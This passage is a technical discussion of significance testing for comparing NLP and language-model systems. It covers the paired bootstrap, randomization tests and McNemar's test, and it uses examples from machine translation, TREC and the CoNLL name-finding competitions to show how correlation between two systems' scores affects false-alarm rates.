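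Hall and Wilson (1991), in *Two Guidelines for Bootstrap Hypothesis Testing*, give an example of a test that fails without this step. They had 20 temperature readings with a mean of 454.6 and a standard error of 4.0, and tested the hypothesis that the true mean was 440. The observed mean is 14.6 degrees from 440, more than three standard errors, so the test should easily reject the hypothesis. Measuring how far the resampled means lay from 440 gave a 5% threshold of 21.0, so the test did not reject. Measuring from the observed mean of 454.6 instead lowered the threshold to 7.4, and the test rejected. Without the correction, the threshold rises as the true mean gets further from the hypothesized one, so the test can miss even a very large difference.

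Koehn's version omits this step because it counts the resamples in which the leading system loses. In the example, zero is two standard deviations below the centre of the resampled differences, so A also loses in about 2.3% of resamples. In effect, the method builds a confidence interval for the difference and checks whether zero lies outside it. The two versions agree when the resampled differences are symmetric around their centre, but can disagree otherwise.

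Researchers call both versions the "paired bootstrap", so a citation may not show which one they ran. The machine translation toolkit Moses includes a script by Fishel, *bootstrap-hypothesis-difference-significance.pl*, that implements the test from Koehn's paper. According to a note in the code, Fishel changed the algorithm in October 2008 to follow Riezler and Maxwell (2005), *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, whose version shifts the differences so that they center on zero.

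### Interchangeable outputs or new test sets

The randomization test and the bootstrap often give similar p-values, but they test different hypotheses. In a randomization test, the sentences stay fixed and only the assignment of responses to systems varies. A small p-value is evidence that the two systems' outputs are not interchangeable on this test set. The test does not require the sentences to be a random sample, so extending the conclusion to other text requires a separate argument that the test set is representative.

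A bootstrap test resamples the sentences and leaves each system's responses unchanged. The result applies to new test sets from the same population, which is usually what researchers care about, but it depends on the sample resembling that population. Riezler and Maxwell consider this dependence a weakness. They quote Eric Noreen's textbook warning that a bootstrap test may reject a true null hypothesis only because the resampled distribution has the wrong shape.

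The randomization test also has a weakness, because it tests whether two systems are interchangeable, and systems can have the same F1 without being interchangeable. One may find many items with low precision, and the other only a few with high precision. Yeh's two methods differ in this way. Of the 86 responses that only one method gave, 71 came from method I and 15 from method II. If each response were equally likely to come from either method, about 43 would come from each, and a split as uneven as 71 to 15 would almost never happen. This split alone is enough to reject the hypothesis that the methods are interchangeable, whatever their F-scores. The p-value of 0.014 is still a useful measure of how unusual the F1 difference is, but it gives only an approximate test of whether the methods have equal F1 in the population.

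This approximation can be good in large samples. Konietschke and Pauly (2013), in *Bootstrapping and permuting paired t-test type statistics*, proved that certain randomization and bootstrap tests for paired data become accurate as the sample grows, even if the paired measurements have differently shaped distributions under the null hypothesis. The data need not be interchangeable. Their result is for averages of differences divided by their standard errors, so it supports randomization for F1 only by analogy.

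### Comparisons on translation systems

Riezler and Maxwell compared the two tests on six variants of one translation system, which they had built to be practically equal. They compared the first variant with each of the other five on 2,000 short sentences, using a translation score called NIST. The bootstrap gave a smaller p-value than the randomization test in all five comparisons. They concluded that the bootstrap is more prone to type I errors (finding a difference where none exists) and recommended the randomization test.

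Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014), in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation*, found a mistake in this comparison. The published bootstrap algorithm shifts the differences to zero in a way that counts only one end of the distribution, so it is a one-sided test. The randomization algorithm counts both ends. Doubling the bootstrap p-values makes the comparison fair, at least approximately:

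| Systems compared | Randomization | Bootstrap as published | Bootstrap doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 1 and 3 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 1 and 4 | 5.0% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 1 and 5 | 7.9% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| 1 and 6 | 2.8% | 1.3% | 2.6% |

After doubling, the largest gap is 0.6 percentage points, and the bootstrap has the higher p-value in two of the five comparisons. The experiment could not have measured error rates well in any case, because all five comparisons involve system 1 and so are not independent. The randomization test also gave p-values of 5% or less in four of them, which suggests that either the test set was unlucky or the systems were not quite equal.

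Graham and colleagues then ran their own comparison on systems from a 2012 translation competition. They used tens of thousands of human ratings, which they collected themselves, to decide which system in each pair was better, if either was. They tested every pair with the randomization test, Koehn's paired bootstrap and a bootstrap shifted to zero, each with four automatic translation scores. For any given score, all three tests matched the human result equally often at the 5% level. They matched it on 52 to 54 of 66 Spanish-to-English pairs, depending on the score, but on only 31 to 34 of 55 English-to-Spanish pairs, which is not clearly better than guessing. The errors came mostly from automatic scores that did not match human judgment, a problem that changing the significance test could not correct.

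### Comparisons on search engines

The largest comparisons come from research on search engines. They usually use data from TREC, a yearly competition in which each system answers a set of queries, called topics. Each system gets a score for every topic, and researchers compare the averages. These per-topic scores allow two simpler kinds of test. The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error. The sign test counts the topics on which each system scores higher, and the Wilcoxon test also accounts for how the differences rank by size.

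Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007), in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, applied these tests, along with the randomization test and the shifted bootstrap, to 18,820 pairs of TREC entries. In one example with 50 topics, the average scores were 0.258 and 0.206, and the two-sided p-values were:

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 1.1% |
| Randomization | 1.4% |
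| Paired t-test | 1.5% |
| Wilcoxon | 5.6% |
| Sign | 32.2% |

Smucker and colleagues found little practical difference between the first three tests across the whole collection. They recommended the randomization test because it makes the fewest assumptions, and advised researchers to stop using the Wilcoxon and sign tests to compare averages. A follow-up, *Agreement Among Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, found less agreement among the three tests when it used as few as 10 topics.

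Agreement between tests does not prove them right. With real systems, nobody knows which pairs are truly equal, so researchers cannot count false alarms. In *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019) fitted statistical models to real TREC scores and simulated new topics from them. They knew the true average of each simulated system, so they could count each test's errors. They computed more than 500 million p-values for sets of 25, 50 and 100 topics.

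The t-test and the randomization test gave false alarms about as often as their significance level implies, so about 5% of the time at the 5% level. The bootstrap's p-values were systematically too small, so it gave too many false alarms, though larger samples reduced the problem. Urbano and colleagues recommend the t-test for averages and the randomization test for other measures, and they recommend abandoning the bootstrap, Wilcoxon and sign tests.

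The bootstrap's errors may occur because resampling slightly underestimates the spread of an average and because a simple bootstrap test, unlike the t-test, doesn't allow for the uncertainty in that estimate. If the differences between systems are normally distributed, a bootstrap test at the 5% level should give false alarms about 6.7% of the time with 25 topics and 5.4% with 100. Hall and Wilson recommend dividing each resampled difference by its own standard error, which removes much of the problem.

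Another simulation gave nearly the opposite results. In *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Parapar, Losada and colleagues found that the bootstrap gave few false alarms but missed more real differences than the other tests. The sign and Wilcoxon tests detected the most real differences, with acceptable false-alarm rates.

Urbano and colleagues object that this study simulated new search results for the same topics. A significance test is supposed to show whether a difference between two given systems would hold up on new topics, so a simulation should keep the systems and vary the topics. The objection is strong, and the theoretical calculation also supports their finding about the bootstrap. The Wilcoxon and sign tests are harder to judge because they do not compare averages. When the differences are skewed, these tests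 can reject the null hypothesis for two systems with the same average, so their error rates depend heavily on the simulated data.

### Choosing a test for F1

The t-test compares averages, so it can't be used for F1, which leaves the randomization test and the paired bootstrap. The retrieval studies show that the choice between these two can matter with a few dozen topics. The calculation that gave 6.7% for 25 topics gives 5.0% for 2,000 independent sentences, so the bootstrap's bias should be negligible at that size.

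Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the paired bootstrap on F1 for programs that analyse sentence structure. They treated a collection of 24,000 sentences as the whole population, so they knew which program in each pair was better. They drew test sets of 1,600 sentences from it and ran the bootstrap on each. In 942 cases the p-value was between 0.04 and 0.06, and in 92% of these the program that scored higher on the test set was also better in the population. They called the test reasonably well calibrated. Like Koehn's figures, the 92% depends on how large the true differences were, and it doesn't measure how often the test wrongly finds a difference between equally good programs.

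These results assume that sentences are independent. Zhu (2020), in *On the Statistical Significance Testing for Natural Language Processing*, points out that sentences from the same article often aren't independent, and uses a block bootstrap, which resamples related sentences as a group. A randomization test can also keep related sentences together by swapping the two systems' outputs for whole articles, as the Message Understanding Conferences did with messages. But 2,000 sentences might come from only a hundred articles, and with so few independent units the bootstrap's bias can become noticeable again.

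## Is it sound to treat the other system's score as a fixed number?

The one-system bootstrap is sound when the number it tests against is fixed. For example, a company might require a true F1 of at least 92.8 before it uses a system, and that requirement doesn't depend on which sentences are in the test set. But if 92.8 is a rival system's published score, it was measured on one sample of text and would have been slightly different on another, so treating it as exact leaves out part of the uncertainty.

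Treating the rival's score as fixed also ignores how the two scores vary together. Researchers normally test both systems on the same sentences, so a test set full of hard sentences lowers both scores. Ignoring this shared variation widens the bounds on the difference, while ignoring the rival's own variation narrows them. The bounds can therefore be too wide or too narrow, depending on how closely the scores move together.

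### The variance of a difference

Call the two scores A and B, and their standard errors s_A and s_B. The score correlation, r, is 1 if the scores rise and fall exactly in step from one test set to the next, 0 if their movements are unrelated, and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B

This comes from expanding a square. On any one test set, A's score deviates from its long-run average by some amount a, and B's deviates from its own by b. The difference between the scores then deviates from its average by a − b, and (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab. Averaged over many test sets, a² becomes s_A², b² becomes s_B² and ab becomes r·s_A·s_B.

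Yeh used this formula to criticise tests that set r to zero. The one-system bootstrap instead keeps only s_A², which gives the right answer only if the other terms cancel. This happens when r = s_B/(2·s_A).

Two systems with similar scores on the same test set usually have similar standard errors, as Yeh found in his own comparisons. If both equal s, the standard error of the difference is

s√(2(1 − r))

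while the one-system bootstrap uses s. The two agree only at r = 0.5. At r = 0 the true figure is 41% larger than s. At r = 1 it is zero, because both systems gain or lose the same amount on every test set, and even a tiny difference would appear on all of them.

### How often equal systems come out different

Suppose two systems have the same true score, and their test scores are normally distributed with the same standard error s and correlation r. With 5% in each tail, the bounds lie 1.645s on either side of the researcher's own score, so the researcher reports a significant difference whenever the two scores are more than 1.645s apart. The probability of this is the probability that a standard normal variable is more than 1.645/√(2(1 − r)) from zero.

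| Score correlation (r) | True standard error of the difference | Equal systems declared different, 5% tails | Equal systems declared different, 2.5% tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41s | 24% | 17% |
| 0.38 | 1.11s | 14% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.00s | 10% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.63s | 1% | 0.2% |

The correlation would be zero if the rival's developers had used a separate test set of the same size, because the two systems would have no hard sentences in common. A gap of 1.645s would then be only 1.16 true standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. If the rival's separate test set were ten times larger, its score would vary much less and the rate would fall to about 12%, so the published score could be treated as nearly fixed.

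Yeh measured a median correlation of 0.38 between the results of systems that used different learning methods. At that correlation, the difficulty of the test items, which affects both systems, offsets most but not all of the variation in the other system's score. A researcher who treats that score as fixed will therefore find a significant difference in about one in seven pairs of equally good systems, instead of the intended one in ten.

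At a correlation of 0.5, the omissions cancel exactly and the rule works as a 10% test. At about 0.65, it works as a 5% test, so a researcher who mistakes the 5% tails for a two-sided 5% test gets the intended error rate by coincidence.

The scores of two variants of one program often have a correlation of 0.8. The difference then varies much less than either score, so the one-system bootstrap gives almost no false alarms but misses many real differences. Suppose s is 0.4 points and one system is truly better by 0.6 points. The one-system bootstrap would detect this difference on 41% of test sets. A test that uses both systems' outputs, at the same 10% level, would require an observed gap of 0.42 points and would detect the difference on 77% of test sets.

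### How closely scores move together in practice

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives shared difficulty as a reason to expect positive correlations between language models. Shared training data is another reason, since two systems that learned from the same examples lack the same knowledge. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expects positive correlations even between unrelated models. None of this establishes how large r is, and the error rates in the table depend heavily on it.

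For accuracy and recall, a researcher with both systems' outputs can estimate r from a single test set. Averaging over n independent items divides the covariance and both variances by n, and the n cancels in the ratio that defines a correlation. The correlation between the two scores is therefore the same as the correlation between the systems' results on individual items. In Yeh's modifier example, both methods found 19 gold relations and neither found 50, while method I alone found 28 and method II alone found 6. The totals are 47 found and 56 missed for method I, and 25 and 78 for method II, so

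r = (19 × 50 − 28 × 6) / √(47 × 56 × 25 × 78) = 0.35

Yeh made ten such comparisons of recall between a memory-based learner and one that learns transformation rules. Both learners trained on the same data, and each comparison used a different subset of 748 grammatical relations. One correlation was −0.05, the other nine were between 0.29 and 0.53, and the median was 0.38. He also made 40 comparisons between variants of the rule learner, which had different starting conditions or different but overlapping training data. Three correlations were between 0.20 and 0.30, 24 between 0.50 and 0.79, and 13 between 0.80 and 1.00.

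The formula above gives false-alarm rates from 17% down to 9% for correlations from 0.29 to 0.53. However, Yeh's ten figures all come from one test set, and some of the subsets overlap (for example, all modifiers and time modifiers alone), so they are not independent measurements.

They also concern recall only. F1 depends on spurious responses too, and two systems can agree on which phrases are easy to find while inventing quite different ones. Yeh did not estimate a correlation for F1, but his published counts for the modifier comparison are detailed enough to do so. Under the delta method, each item affects F1 in proportion to

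2 × correct − F1 × (found + gold)

where the counts are for that item alone. For method I, with an F1 of 0.475, this is 1.05 for a correct relation and −0.475 for one it missed or invented. For method II the values are 1.30 and −0.352. An item that is neither gold nor found by a method counts as zero for that method. Correlating the two methods' values over all 160 items gives 0.33, close to the 0.35 for recall.

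The same calculation gives standard errors of 4.4 and 5.1 points for the two F-scores, and the variance formula gives 5.5 points for their difference. Method I's lead of 12.3 points is 2.2 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of 1.3%. Yeh's randomization test gave 1.4%. A one-system bootstrap of method I's outputs would use 4.4 points instead of 5.5 and give a p-value of about 0.3%, which exaggerates the evidence.

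*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models question by question, on tests that included mathematics and coding. On most tests, the standard error of the difference between two models was about equal to the standard error of one model's accuracy. This implies a correlation near 0.5, the value at which the one-system bootstrap gives the right standard error.

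Wang explains the pattern with a simple model. Models of a given ability answer each question correctly with some probability u, which depends on the question. Two such models answer independently, so they disagree with probability 2u(1 − u). Wang assumes that u follows a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the overall accuracy, which makes most questions either very easy or very hard. The average of 2u(1 − u) is then p(1 − p), which is also the variance of one model's result on a random question. Two models with 50% accuracy would thus disagree on 25% of questions, compared with 50% if their results were unrelated.

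The correlation is sometimes far from 0.5. Wang found that when models score near the level of guessing on a multiple-choice test, their results look almost independent, which would put the false-alarm rate near 24%. The correlation can be much higher than 0.5 when each model's score is averaged over several answers to the same question. Language models often give different answers when asked again, and averaging removes much of this randomness but leaves the effect of question difficulty, which the models share. Wang's typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, imply correlations of roughly 0.75 to 0.95 between averaged scores. All of Wang's data are for accuracy, so they support a correlation of 0.5 for F1 only by analogy.

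Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, trained the same neural network many thousands of times with different random numbers and compared the F1 scores of the trained versions in pairs with a paired bootstrap. When the task was finding English names in the test set of the 2003 competition, pairs with a p-value between 4% and 5% differed by 0.42 points on average. In a one-sided test, such a p-value corresponds to a difference of about 1.7 standard errors, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.25 points. A single system that scores around 90 on this test set has a standard error of about 0.4 points, judging by the organisers' bounds for the best system in 2003. Solving 0.25 = 0.4 × √(2(1 − r)) gives a correlation of about 0.8 between the two systems' scores. This is a rough estimate because it combines figures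 for different systems, but it agrees with Yeh's results for variants of one learner.

### The name-finding competitions of 2002 and 2003

The Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) regularly holds a shared task, a competition in which teams build systems for the same data. In 2002 and 2003 the task was to find names in news text. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2002 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang, 2002) gave the scores of twelve systems without bounds, but the competition's web page, *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (I)*, adds bounds and claims about significance. In 2003, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder applied the one-system bootstrap to each of sixteen systems, with 250 resamples and 5% tails.

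These were the organisers' verdicts on first place:

| Test set | Best system | Second system | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, 2002 | Carreras and colleagues, 81.39 ± 1.5 | Florian, 79.05 ± 1.4 | Yes |
| Dutch, 2002 | Carreras and colleagues, 77.05 ± 1.5 | Wu and colleagues, 75.36 ± 1.6 | Yes |
| English, 2003 | Florian and colleagues, 88.76 ± 0.7 | Chieu and Ng, 88.31 ± 0.7 | No |
| German, 2003 | Florian and colleagues, 72.41 ± 1.3 | Klein and colleagues, 71.90 ± 1.2 | No |

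The Spanish winner used information besides the training data. Without it, the system scored 79.28, which the organisers did not consider significantly better than Florian's 79.05. On the German test, the third system, from Zhang and Johnson, scored 71.27 and was also within the winner's bounds. The third English system, from Klein and colleagues, scored 86.07, far below the winner's lower bound.

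Some of these conclusions depend on the correlation, r, between the two systems' scores. The printed bounds are about 1.645 standard errors from each score, so dividing that distance by 1.645 gives the standard error for the variance formula. For the Spanish winner's lead of 2.34 points, the two-sided p-value is about 6% if the scores are uncorrelated, and lower with any positive correlation. The Dutch lead of 1.69 points is less secure, with a p-value of about 11% if r is 0.38 and 0.5% if r is 0.8. The English winner's lead of 0.45 points is significant at the 10% level only if r is above about 0.8.

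The organisers did not need to guess the correlation, because they held every system's outputs. CoNLL's 2003 web page, *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (II)*, links to the output files of all sixteen systems, so anyone can still run a paired test on them. Pairing would not have required more computing. Scoring 250 resamples for each of sixteen systems takes 4,000 F-scores per language. If the organisers had scored all sixteen systems on the same 250 resampled sets of sentences, the same number of F-scores would have given them the distribution of the difference for each of the 120 pairs.

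One-system bounds are easier to report, since a results table needs only one extra number per system, while paired results need one for every pair. But Wang shows that a single error bar per system can't be right for every comparison. Two systems may be nearly identical to each other and very different from a third, in which case the difference between the similar two varies much less from sample to sample than the difference between either one and the third. Bestgen recommends that competition platforms calculate confidence intervals for differences by default, since organisers can do this easily. According to Reimers and Gurevych, the organisers of CoNLL's parsing competition were using the paired bootstrap by 2017.

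The 2003 web page also labels scores outside the bounds as significantly different with "p<0.05", but the bounds leave 5% in each tail, so a two-sided test is at the 10% level. Even that level is correct only if r is 0.5.

### When the rule contradicts itself

If system A is significantly different from system B, then B should be significantly different from A. The one-system rule does not guarantee this, because the result depends on which system's outputs the researcher resamples.

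In the English results for 2003, for example, Curran and Clark's system scored 84.89 ± 0.9, so its bounds run from 83.99 to 85.79. Bender and colleagues' system scored 83.92 ± 1.0, which puts its score just outside those bounds. But its own bounds run from 82.92 to 84.92, and they include Curran and Clark's score. If each team had seen only the other's published score, Curran and Clark could have claimed a significant improvement, while Bender and colleagues would have found no significant difference.

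Another example is in the Dutch results for 2002, where Patrick and colleagues scored 71.36 ± 1.6 and Jansche scored 69.68 ± 1.7, a difference of 1.68 points. Jansche's score is outside the bounds for Patrick and colleagues' system, but their score is inside the bounds for Jansche's.

Rounding and random draws may have contributed to the contradiction. Each bound of the interval for Bender's system has a Monte Carlo error of about 0.08 points, and Curran and Clark's score is only 0.03 points inside the interval, so another run could have put it outside. More resamples would remove accidental contradictions of this kind, but not those that arise because one system's score truly varies more than the other's. In that case, the two tests give opposite results for any difference that lies between the half-widths of the two intervals. Testing the difference itself avoids the problem, because A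 − B and B − A have the same standard error.

### Overlapping intervals

Some researchers compute an interval for each system and report a significant difference only if the intervals do not overlap. This is a separate mistake, and it usually makes the test too strict. If both systems have standard error s, a difference above 1.645s falls outside one system's 90% interval, but two 90% intervals separate only when the difference exceeds 3.29s. Even if the scores are uncorrelated, 3.29s is 2.33 true standard errors of the difference, so the rule finds a significant difference between equal systems only 2% of the time instead of 10%. At a correlation of 0.5, the rate is 0.1%. Because it is so strict, the rule also misses many real differences.

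The intervals for Zhang and Johnson's English system (85.50 ± 0.9) and Bender's (83.92 ± 1.0) overlap between 84.60 and 84.92, but each score is well outside the other system's interval. For the difference of 1.58 points, the variance formula gives a two-sided p-value of about 5% with no correlation and 1.4% with a correlation of 0.38. Either way, the difference would be significant at the 10% level that these intervals imply.

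*A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, following Greenland and colleagues, lists as a common error the belief that overlapping intervals mean there is no significant difference. Inferring a difference from intervals that do not overlap is safer, because the difference is then significant at the corresponding level as long as the correlation is not negative.

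Narrower intervals can make the overlap check behave like an ordinary test. For two uncorrelated scores with equal standard errors, intervals of about 83% stop overlapping exactly when the difference reaches significance at the two-sided 5% level. *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that 84% intervals imitate 5% tests well for normal and log-normal data. But the right width also depends on the correlation r between the scores. At r = 0.5, the intervals would need to be 67%, so a researcher who knows only the two separate intervals must assume a value for r to choose the width.

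### The case for using it as a rough screen

The method's errors are moderate where researchers need it most. A rival system whose outputs are missing usually comes from another team, which often used a different learning method on the same training data. For such pairs of systems, nine of Yeh's ten correlations imply false-alarm rates between 9% and 17%, when the intended rate is 10%. Bounds with 2.5% in each tail would lower the range to 4–10%. Wang recommends the same approximation, that the standard error of a difference is about equal to that of one score, as the quickest of three ways to judge a result. When accuracy matters more, Wang suggests measuring the variation directly.

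The alternative is often to rank the systems by score without any test. Bestgen points out that ranking remains popular partly because it requires only the scores. A ranking puts one of two equally good systems ahead on almost every test set, so even a rule with a 24% false-alarm rate would prevent most unfounded claims of improvement.

A large enough difference is also safe to call significant at any non-negative correlation, provided that the two standard errors are about equal. If the unit is the distance from the score to one of its 5% bounds, a difference of more than 1.4 units is significant at the two-sided 10% level even if r is zero, and one of more than 1.7 units at the 5% level. For the English winner in 2003, with bounds of 0.7 points, these thresholds are about 1.0 and 1.2 points, and the third-placed system was 2.7 points behind. A difference between 1 and 1.4 units is outside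 the bounds but could still fail a proper test if the correlation is low.

A score inside the bounds is harder to interpret. With a correlation of 0.8, a difference of only 0.63 units is significant at the 10% level, so the screen can easily miss a small but consistent improvement. Such a miss is most likely when the systems are two versions of the same program. In that case the researcher can usually produce both sets of outputs and should run a paired bootstrap or a randomization test instead.

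## What more can be learned when only the other system's score is published?

When two systems are run on the same test set, the main unknown for a researcher who has only their own outputs and the other system's published score is r, the correlation between the two systems' scores. The researcher can still calculate how large r would have to be for the difference to be significant, then judge whether two systems of that kind are likely to be that strongly correlated.

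### The correlation a claim needs

A difference d is significant at the two-sided 10% level if it is at least 1.645 times its standard error, which is s√(2(1 − r)) when both scores have the standard error s. Solving for r gives

r ≥ 1 − ½ × (d / (1.645 × s))²

A test at the 5% level uses 1.96 instead of 1.645. This table shows the formula applied to the noun phrase finder from 2002, which scored 93.34 with a standard deviation of 0.24.

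| Published score | Difference | Lowest r for significance at 10% | Lowest r for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.22 | 0.88 | any | −0.75 |
| 93.86 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 93.26 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 92.8 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 92.03 | 1.31 | any | any |
| 91.6 | 1.74 | any | any |

Tjong Kim Sang judged every score except 93.26 to be significantly different from 93.34. For 94.22, 92.03 and 91.6, the difference is significant at the 10% level whatever the correlation is, so treating these scores as fixed did not lead to a wrong conclusion.

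The conclusions about 93.86 and 92.8 hold only if the two systems' results have at least a weak positive correlation. Yeh found correlations of at least 0.29 in nine of ten comparisons between different learning methods, so both conclusions are probably right at the 10% level. At the 5% level the outcome is unclear, because Yeh's median correlation of 0.38 would give p-values of 5.2% for 93.86 and 4.3% for 92.8.

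The score of 92.8 is rounded to one decimal, so the required correlation could be anywhere between −0.12 and 0.23. But Muñoz and colleagues also published a precision of 92.4% and a recall of 93.1%, which narrow the unrounded score to between 92.75 and 92.80. The difference is therefore at least 0.54 points, and the required correlation is at most 0.06.

For the score of 93.26, the difference would be significant only if r were at least 0.98. This score belongs to the earlier version of the same program, so a high correlation is likely, but 0.98 is extreme even so. The new version's precision was 0.38 points higher and its recall 0.22 points lower, so the outputs changed more than the 0.08-point difference in F1 suggests. The difference is probably not significant, although only a paired test could confirm this.

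These figures assume that both scores have the same standard error. Without that assumption, the condition is

r ≥ (s_A² + s_B² − (d/1.645)²) / (2 × s_A × s_B)

If the rival systems' standard errors follow the approximate formula for F1, the required correlation is about 0.10 for both 93.86 and 92.8, so the assumption matters little here. It would matter more if a rival's score were much higher or lower, but then the difference would usually be significant regardless of the assumption.

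### The limits on McNemar's statistic

For accuracy, the two published scores also limit how often the systems can disagree. In McNemar's test, b counts the items that only the first system got right, and c counts those that only the second got right. The scores fix b − c and restrict b + c to a range.

Suppose the systems score 90% and 88% on 1,000 items, so they make 100 and 120 errors. If they share w of these errors, then b = 120 − w and c = 100 − w, and they disagree on 220 − 2w items. Since w can be anything from 0 to 100, the number of disagreements lies between 20 and 220. The square root of McNemar's statistic is

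z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 20 / √(220 − 2w)

| Shared errors | Disagreements | z | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 4.47 | below 0.001% |
| 58 | 104 | 1.96 | 5% |
| 50 | 120 | 1.83 | 7% |
| 12 | 196 | 1.43 | 15% |
| 0 | 220 | 1.35 | 18% |

The two accuracies are therefore compatible with anything from almost no evidence of a difference to overwhelming evidence. If the systems' errors were unrelated, the systems would share about 12 errors. The difference is significant at the 5% level if they share at least 58, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between their results on individual items.

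Sometimes the published accuracies are enough to determine whether a difference is significant. When both systems are right more than half the time, the number of disagreements can't exceed the total number of errors. A lead of more than 1.96 times the square root of that total is therefore significant however the errors overlap. In the example, a rival with an accuracy of 87% would be significantly worse, because the lead of 30 items exceeds 1.96 × √230, or 29.7. A lead of five items is never significant in the exact test, because the two-sided p-value is 6% even when the systems disagree on only those five items.

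### Estimating agreement from other systems

To narrow the range, a researcher can measure how closely other, similar systems agree. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports score correlations among 395 language models on 28,659 test questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The correlation was about 0.50 between models from different providers, and 0.60 when the models had similar accuracy. Within 12 families of related models, the average correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. A few nearly identical models reached 0.985, so the 0.98 required in the noun phrase example is possible, but only for systems that hardly differ.

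The correlation must be calculated for the score that researchers compare. The leaderboard ranks models by their average accuracy over several tests, with each test weighted equally regardless of size. Yang and Chen trained five versions of one small model and scored them on two of these tests, MMLU (14,042 exam questions) and GSM8K (1,319 mathematics problems). The correlation between versions was 0.90 when all the questions were pooled, but only 0.46 for the average of the two test scores. It was lower for the average because GSM8K, being smaller, has much more sampling error and caused 91% of the variation in the average, and the versions agreed less on GSM8K than on MMLU.

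The correlation r also depends on the resampling unit. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.92. A researcher who computes bounds for F1 by resampling sentences should therefore estimate r from resampled sentences too, by taking two systems with available outputs, scoring both on each resample, and correlating their F-scores.

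For McNemar's test, the useful figure is the share of items on which two systems are both right or both wrong. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, needed to predict this share to calculate statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a real difference. They obtained the outputs of ten strong language models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and fitted a line to 270 comparisons between pairs of models:

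agreement = 0.414 + 0.582 × lower accuracy − 0.466 × difference in accuracy

The line explains 97% of the variation in agreement. For accuracies of 90% and 88%, it predicts 91.7% agreement, or about 83 disagreements in 1,000 items. This gives z = 2.2 and a p-value of 2.8%. A similar line for SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test, predicts about 70 disagreements, which gives a p-value of 1.7%. If the two systems resemble the models in this study, the difference is probably significant.

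That condition matters because the 270 comparisons reuse the same ten models, and the SQuAD line is based on only 14 comparisons. Card and colleagues warn that a straight line may not fit other datasets.

Agreement also differs greatly between test sets. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions that need less memory. The median disagreement was 4.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 14.0% on MMLU. In the 1,000-item example, a disagreement of 4.8% would give a p-value of 0.4%, and 14.0% would give a p-value of 9%. These p-values are only illustrative, because the models in Singh's data had accuracies much lower than 90%, but the gap between them is a good reason to take the comparison pairs from the same test set.

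Close scores don't guarantee close agreement either. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of these the two still disagreed on some items. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 questions, compression changed 17% of answers from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right.

If the rival's outputs are available for other data from the same source, they are a better guide to how much the two systems agree than any third system. Developers often publish results on a validation set, which they use to tune a system before the final test. Card and colleagues compared 144 systems on SQuAD 2.0 and found that agreement on the validation set predicted agreement on the test set almost perfectly (r = 0.99). When no outputs are available for measuring agreement, they suggest a default from the literature on clinical trials,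 with low, middle and high assumptions. In their data, the middle assumption gave nearly the same results as the fitted line.

### Judging other people's claims from reported scores

A reader who has neither system's outputs can apply the same reasoning to a published comparison. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke et al., 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. The papers covered either classification, such as deciding whether an image shows a disease, or segmentation, which is marking the exact area of an organ or tumour. More than 80% printed the best method's results in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers included a significance test.

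Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the second-ranked method in a paper is really at least as good as the first. This was possible for the 43 classification and 131 segmentation papers that had a separate test set and reported its size and the necessary scores. The prior favours neither method, so the resulting probability is close to a one-sided p-value, although it has a different meaning.

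Christodoulou and colleagues could not use the real agreement between the methods in any of their calculations. For classification, they assumed that both methods were right on 67% of the images, the median for five neural networks on 12 other imaging tasks. The segmentation papers used the Dice coefficient, which is F1 calculated on the pixels of an image. For these papers, Christodoulou and colleagues used the variance formula for a difference, with a correlation of 0.67, the median among 19 methods in an earlier competition. They also had to estimate many of the standard deviations, because only five segmentation papers reported one for an independent test set.

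| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Median lead of the best method | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Papers with a probability above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with a probability above 30% | 58% | 25% |

Christodoulou and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion when they assumed lower or higher agreement. But their assumption that both methods are right on 67% of the images is a weak point in the classification results, because it is often impossible. Two methods with accuracies of 90% and 88%, for example, must both be right on between 78% and 88% of the images. In such cases Christodoulou and colleagues moved the assumed value to the nearest limit, here 78%, at which the methods share no errors.

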